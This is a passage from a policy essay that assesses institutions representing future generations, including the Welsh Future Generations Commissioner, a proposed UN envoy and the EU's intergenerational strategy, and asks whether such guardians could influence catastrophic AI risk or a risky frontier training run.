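Unlike a lawyer's living client, future people cannot tell their guardian what they want or dismiss the guardian. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, supports representing them but points out that anyone can claim that their own political agenda is good for future generations, and asks "who's to judge?" When the Welsh commissioner and government disagreed over the M4, for example, no future person could settle the argument. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, expects the representation of future generations to remain inadequate.

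Baumann adds that today's choices will shape the values of the people who later judge them. Suppose a Red and a Blue ideology are competing, and the winner will dominate permanently. Whichever wins, future people will hold that ideology and approve of its victory, so their approval is not a reason to support one side over the other.

In *Representing future generations*, Thompson argues that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process. This partly answers the objection that guardians cannot know what future people will want, because a guardian can instead concentrate on making sure that people in 2150 will still be able to decide for themselves.

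Another reply is to forecast what future people will think. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes regular surveys on whether policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier were mistakes. People could bet now on the results of future surveys, and the odds would show how bettors expect later generations to judge today's decisions. Baumann likes the idea but doubts that it would work as well over 100 years.

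For existential risk, part of this objection is easy to answer. A guardian can know that future people would rather not live through an engineered pandemic without knowing what they will think of motorways. Extinction is a harder case, because afterwards there would be nobody whose interests the guardian had failed to protect, and nobody to answer Christiano's survey. The guardian would have to speak for people who might never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether such people have interests. A mandate to protect future generations therefore fits a catastrophe with survivors better than extinction.

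### Incentives and capture

Jess Riedel, a physicist, asked in 2020 why the new bodies John and MacAskill proposed would behave better than existing ones. Riedel worried that business groups and political parties might capture the research institutes. Members of a futures assembly would have a mandate to help future people, but nobody would reward them for helping or check whether they had. Opponents of a project might also use posterity impact assessments to delay it for short-term reasons, as they already do with environmental assessments.

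John replied that lotteries, professional associations and frequent changes of staff would make the institutes harder to capture. Most people already care somewhat about the future, he said, and the assembly would remove the elections and donors that discourage acting on that concern, though it would not give its members any new motive. He found the question about impact assessments the hardest. An independent research body, rather than politicians, could write them, he thought, but he remained unsure how to stop people from using them mainly as a weapon.

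Riedel's questions are even harder to answer for a guardian. Lobbyists have to persuade only one person instead of a whole assembly, and politicians usually choose that person and fund the office, as ministers do in Wales. A long term without reappointment and a budget set outside government would make the guardian less dependent on politicians, but they would not give the guardian any reason to work hard on unlikely disasters instead of popular causes.

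John and MacAskill's delayed pensions are meant to provide that reason, and in principle a guardian could be given such a pension too. But they work badly for existential risk. If a guardian's advice cuts the chance of a catastrophe from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, the world will almost certainly look the same 30 years later as it would have without the advice. Whoever sets the pension would therefore have to judge the quality of the advice rather than its result.

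### Political will

Baumann also raises the objection that voters and politicians who care about the future can pass good policies without a special office, while those who don't care have no reason to create one. He gives the example of Germany, which made animal protection a constitutional goal in 2002 without much changing for animals.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Baumann's post, John answered that the same reasoning would imply that women did not need the vote and that laws against discrimination were pointless. He argued that laws change what people regard as acceptable, so a weak institution can create some of the support that a stronger one will need. Baumann agreed that institutions might shift attitudes and said he had not meant to endorse the objection, at least in a strong form.

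John is right that the dilemma is too simple. People can care about the future in general and still neglect it in a budget crisis, and an office can remind them. But once women had the vote, they could use it to defend their position, which unborn people can never do. Low public awareness of the Welsh Act is also discouraging for his theory, since an institution can hardly change the attitudes of people who have not heard of it.

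### The interests of living people

The last objection is that the absence of future people from politics is not the main reason governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only a country's present citizens, already justifies far more prevention than governments pay for.

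The argument relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will pay to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from what people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

As an illustration, take a country of 330 million people, roughly the size of the United States, and a programme that cuts the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points:

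- 330 million people × 0.001 = 330,000 expected deaths prevented
- 330,000 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

On these assumptions, the programme would be worth up to $3.3 trillion to the people already living there. This figure excludes any benefit to foreigners or to people not yet born. A programme that achieved only a hundredth as much would still be worth $33 billion.

The illustration's weak point is its cut of 0.1 percentage points in risk, because nobody can measure such a change. Founders Pledge cites Ord's estimate of a 1-in-10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and Ben Garfinkel's estimate of between 0.1% and 1%. If the lowest figure is right, a cut that large would eliminate all of this century's existential risk from AI. But prevention could be far less effective than in the illustration and still be a bargain.

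Defenders of guardians can reply that future people would gain much more than $3.3 trillion if humanity survived, so governments that leave them out still spend too little. This is true, but it matters mainly once a government has done everything worth doing for people alive today, and no government seems close to that. Shulman and Thornley think a government that got that far would have removed almost as much existential risk as one that followed a strongly longtermist policy.

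Living people can vote, and their governments still neglect risks to their lives, so the lack of representation for future people is probably not the main problem at present. More likely causes are those John and MacAskill list under knowledge and institutions, such as short budget periods, poor information and the lack of credit for preventing a disaster. Baumann doubts part of this explanation, because second-term American presidents cannot be re-elected, yet they do not seem to plan much further ahead.

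A guardian might still help, if only because it would be someone's job to ask about unlikely disasters. But an official responsible for catastrophic risk, like the one Ord recommends, could ask the same questions on behalf of living people, without having to explain what the unborn want. Requiring departments to include such disasters in their normal cost-benefit analysis would address the problem more directly than either official.

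## The United Nations envoy, and what guardians have done about AI

In 2021 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations in *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the future of international cooperation. Malta had suggested a similar post almost thirty years earlier. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in New York, with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, describes the Declaration as the first agreement between governments to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. She writes as a supporter of such offices, having served as Gibraltar's Commissioner for Future Generations and chaired an international network of them.

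The Pact opens with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The most concrete commitments on AI are in the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on governing it. Neither depends on the envoy, so anyone who became envoy would start after the UN had given much of its work on AI to other people.

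The Declaration is much weaker on the envoy. Governments only "take note of the Secretary-General's proposal", according to the United Nations page that tracks the commitment. The General Assembly agreed in 2001 that this phrase means neither approval nor disapproval. It does not oblige anyone to appoint or fund an envoy. Governments were firmer about the follow-up, deciding to hold a high-level meeting in 2028 to review how well they had carried out the Declaration.

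The envoy's job would be to help governments implement the Declaration and to argue for long-term thinking across the UN. In *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (United Nations University, October 2025), Adam Day suggests that the envoy could also promote "intergenerational impact assessments", which resemble John and MacAskill's posterity impact assessments, and collect good practice from places like Wales. But Day accepts that an envoy could not force governments to be more ambitious or directly influence the budget. As described, the envoy would have no power even as strong as the Welsh section 20 review, which obliges a public body to provide evidence and reply.

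### An envoy without a budget

A few weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint an envoy "in the coming weeks", but Guterres did not. In June 2025 the governments on the UN's budget committee refused to create the post, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out.

UN officials nevertheless finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal by their deadline of 31 July 2025. According to the tracker, this milestone is "Completed", but the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms. Those reforms, known as UN80, began in 2025 as a search for cuts of about 20%, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding.

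Day thinks the refusal was a mistake. The UN has to decide which of its many tasks to drop, and he argues that an envoy could stop it from choosing savings that will cost more later, such as cuts to disaster response. This is a sensible use for the post. However, he overstates the UN's commitment when he writes that it "has already agreed on a role", because the text only took note of one.

A working group led by Jamaica and New Zealand then studied how the UN creates and reviews its mandates. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in March 2026, but the envoy stayed on hold, with no sign of an appointment as of early December. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have to decide whether to try again before the 2028 review.

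It is hard to know how much of this was about money. A committee looking for 20% cuts would refuse most new posts, including good ones. But one envoy would be cheap by UN standards, and governments evidently thought other things mattered more. They are unlikely to have feared the envoy's powers, since the envoy would have had almost none. This is another reason to doubt that giving a guardian little power makes it politically safe.

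Some quieter work has continued. Guterres's office was to set up a network of officials responsible for future generations in each part of the UN, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a group of supportive governments. Tilbury thinks such routine arrangements may prove as important as the envoy. They are easier to start, but the evidence for them so far consists of plans and meetings.

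### The European strategy

Tilbury contrasts the UN's delay with the European Commission, which adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, is responsible for the strategy. He is part of the EU's executive, unlike the Welsh commissioner, who is supposed to be independent of the government he advises.

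The strategy mainly commits the Commission to changing its own procedures. The Commission promises to use foresight, impact assessments and public participation when it makes policy. Its existing "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, will become part of the EU's standard process for preparing laws. The Commission will also finish an index of inequality between generations and report on progress in early 2028, in time for the UN review.

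The rest of the strategy covers education, jobs, housing, health care, inherited wealth and declining regions. Tilbury's account mentions neither AI nor catastrophic risk. An impact assessment could consider both, but the strategy as she describes it is mostly about fairness between people who are already alive. A Youth Check assesses how a law will affect a 20-year-old, who can vote. It would need a much longer horizon to cover people born in 2100.

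According to Tilbury, the EU took eighteen months to turn the UN's Declaration into a strategy, with a named commissioner and a way to hold the Commission to account. If so, the Declaration has influenced EU policy despite its weak wording. But it cannot explain why the EU created the commissioner's post. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, chose Micallef for the intergenerational fairness job on 17 September 2024, five days before the summit opened.

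### AI on the Welsh commissioner's agenda

The Welsh commissioner is therefore a better test of what guardians do about AI, because Derek Walker holds a working office and has chosen AI as a priority. AI was already a focus of his strategy for 2023 to 2030. According to a summary in Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), the reasons were that AI might improve health care, transport and education, but Wales lacked skills, infrastructure and data, and almost one in five people did not have basic digital skills. The strategy also aimed for Wales to adopt AI in a way that supported human rights and fairness.

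These concerns are about who will benefit from AI and whether Wales is ready for it. Existential-risk researchers worry instead that a very capable system might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe.

The 2025–26 annual report from Future Generations Wales treats AI, along with food, as a "critical focus" in a chapter of about three pages. *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new government from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, places both subjects under the mission for a "Well-being Economy".

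Work on food has produced more visible results. In *A year of impact powering change*, Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, says his office helped secure a government commitment to a national food strategy and encouraged 15 councils to plan for food shortages and other disruption. A scheme to supply Welsh vegetables to schools grew from six local authorities to 18. His list of the year's achievements includes nothing on AI. The office may have given advice on AI, since it counts 492 occasions when it advised someone, but Walker evidently had no comparable success to report.

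### The call for a pause on data centres

Walker took a much stronger position in November 2026, when he called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales. Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that he wanted the pause to last until national guidance and safeguards were in place. He also wanted decisions about data centres to follow the Well-being of Future Generations Act.

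The scale of the plans explains much of the concern. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) puts Welsh data centre capacity in 2024 at 154 megawatts (MW), the highest in Great Britain outside London. Developers have since proposed the following:

| Location | Proposed capacity |
|---|---|
| Cardiff, first site | 148 MW |
| Cardiff, second site | 150 MW |
| Newport | 200 MW |
| Anglesey | 349 MW |
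| Bridgend | about 600 MW |

Together these total about 1,450 MW, more than nine times the 2024 figure. Developers may not build them all, but even 1,000 MW would equal 13% of Wales's 2024 generating capacity. The extra demand would also make Wales's 2035 target for renewable electricity even harder to meet. Water use is another concern, because AI chips get very hot and often need liquid cooling.

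Welsh planning policy, unlike its English and Scottish counterparts, does not explicitly mention data centres. Councils must therefore judge each application without national guidance on how many data centres Wales needs or where they should go. Granting Walker's request would fill that gap, and the request fits the Act well. Without national guidance, five councils could each approve a reasonable project while nobody considers their combined effect on the grid.

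The call has no legal force, and Walker has no power to stop councils from approving applications. His section 20 review of energy policy might examine the electricity demand from data centres, but it would only produce recommendations.

Welsh ministers can intervene. In September they issued a holding direction over plans for a data centre on a park-and-ride site in the east of Cardiff. Molloy (2026), in *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*, says this could take the decision away from councillors. In November ministers "called in" an application for a very large data centre on the same side of the city, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Shipton (2026), in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, reports that campaigners had feared councillors would approve it. Ministers acted more than a week before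 the press reported Walker's call, so this is not evidence that they were responding to him.

Walker did not start the campaign either. Friends of the Earth's petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, was already running in October. Its complaints are about electricity, water, extreme heat and air pollution. The countryside charity CPRW backed Walker in December and wants a pause until someone has assessed the data centres' combined environmental impact (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

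The UK and Welsh governments have other priorities. Andy Burnham, the UK Prime Minister, said in September that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" on data centres, and argued that they could attract investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). The UK Government has designated two AI Growth Zones in Wales, where it wants to speed up construction, and expects £10 billion of investment in the southern one. The Welsh Government welcomes both zones in its *AI plan for Wales* because they will "accelerate the build-out of our AI data centres". Adam Price, the Welsh cabinet minister, has said it is crucial that Wales benefits from hosting them.

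Walker's call seems to have been about energy, water and planning rather than catastrophic risk. "Safeguards" is a broad word, but his conditions for ending the pause concern how Wales approves buildings. A data centre that ran on offshore wind and recycled its water could presumably meet them, whatever models a company trained inside it. A pause might slow AI development slightly by limiting computing power, but companies could build elsewhere, and Burnham has made clear that the rest of the UK is open to them.

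The Act gives Walker good reasons to worry about electricity and water. But longtermists who want a guardian because of AI should not assume that a guardian who takes up AI will share their main concern.

### Could a guardian affect a dangerous training run?

Suppose a company plans to start training a much more capable AI model in two months. Some of its researchers think the model could help people make biological weapons, or speed up AI research so much that nobody would have time to check the next model properly. The directors disagree, and a competitor is close behind.

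Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legislation for roughly this situation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. The table compares his proposal with the two kinds of guardian.

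| | Welsh-style commissioner | UN envoy | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Public bodies in Wales | Helping governments to carry out the Declaration | Companies that build the most capable models |
| **Expertise** | A small office with a very broad remit | None yet, as nobody holds the post | Specialist testers and evaluators |
| **Access** | Evidence from a public body under review | Whatever governments or companies volunteer | Evaluators inside the company |
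| **Power** | Recommendations | Advocacy | Government can block the training |
| **Time** | Months for a review | Next major review in 2028 | Testing, then a wait before the model helps build its successor |

The commissioner would struggle even if the company were based in Cardiff. He could not open a section 20 review of a private company, only of how the Welsh Government dealt with it. Such a review would also be slow. His energy review was not due to settle its formal focus until more than two months after it opened, and in this example the training would have started by then.

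The UN envoy could make a speech and might get a meeting with the directors. An envoy respected by both the American and Chinese governments might help them agree on limits. But the directors would have no duty to reveal their test results, and the envoy would have no technical staff to interpret them unless the UN paid for some.

Stronger guardians would not have done much better. In Israel, Shlomo Shoham could delay only bills and demand documents only from public bodies. In Hungary, Sándor Fülöp could join court cases, but the one over the radar station at Pécs took two years. A ruling two years after a training run began would come long after people had started using the model.

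A parliament could pass a law giving a guardian access to AI companies, a staff of engineers and the power to stop a training run. The office would then be an AI regulator, and the interests of living people would be enough to justify it.

Amodei's plan also has problems. He heads a company that it would regulate, and a national law cannot easily reach a competitor in another country. The 60-to-90-day wait would begin only once the stronger model existed, so the decision to train it would depend on the risk assessment and the power to block. Evaluators could also miss a danger. But each part of the plan would directly affect the company's decision, whereas a guardian would have to persuade someone else to act.

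The two could work together. A guardian might use the waiting period to publish an opinion on the risks that evaluators had found, and ask who had agreed to accept them. This role would be modest, close to the one Shoham had with bills, and would depend on the regulator sharing its information.

### Changing norms and agendas

Defenders of guardians can fairly object that this is a test for regulators. A guardian may have influence years earlier, by making politicians take a danger seriously enough to pass a law like the one Amodei wants, and that effect would not be visible in any single training run.

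There is some evidence for it in Wales. Before Walker's 2025 report, only half of the country's Public Services Boards, which bring together local public bodies, were working on climate change risk assessments. According to the July briefing, all 13 now are. Public bodies have adopted 22% of the report's recommendations and accepted another 30%, though they had no duty to adopt any. These are the commissioner's own figures, and some bodies might have acted anyway, but the boards' progress in about a year is encouraging.

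Walker could try something similar with AI. Welsh ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of the May 2026 election, and his office is helping to prepare it. He could press ministers to include an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems. He could also ask each health board how it would cope if AI-assisted hackers shut down its computers. He would need little new legal power to ask such questions, and a commissioner with a respected office may get answers that a campaign group would not.

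It is less clear that a guardian is the best person to ask them. When Walker made his recommendation, climate risk already had scientific panels, government targets and many local officials devoted to it. He would first have to build up expertise on catastrophic AI risk, and his choice of data centres as a topic suggests that public concern about electricity and water influences the office's agenda more than catastrophic risk does. The UN envoy could start with more attention from governments, but only if somebody is appointed and paid. The next formal review of the Declaration is in September 2028, and a company that trained a new model every six months would finish three more before then.
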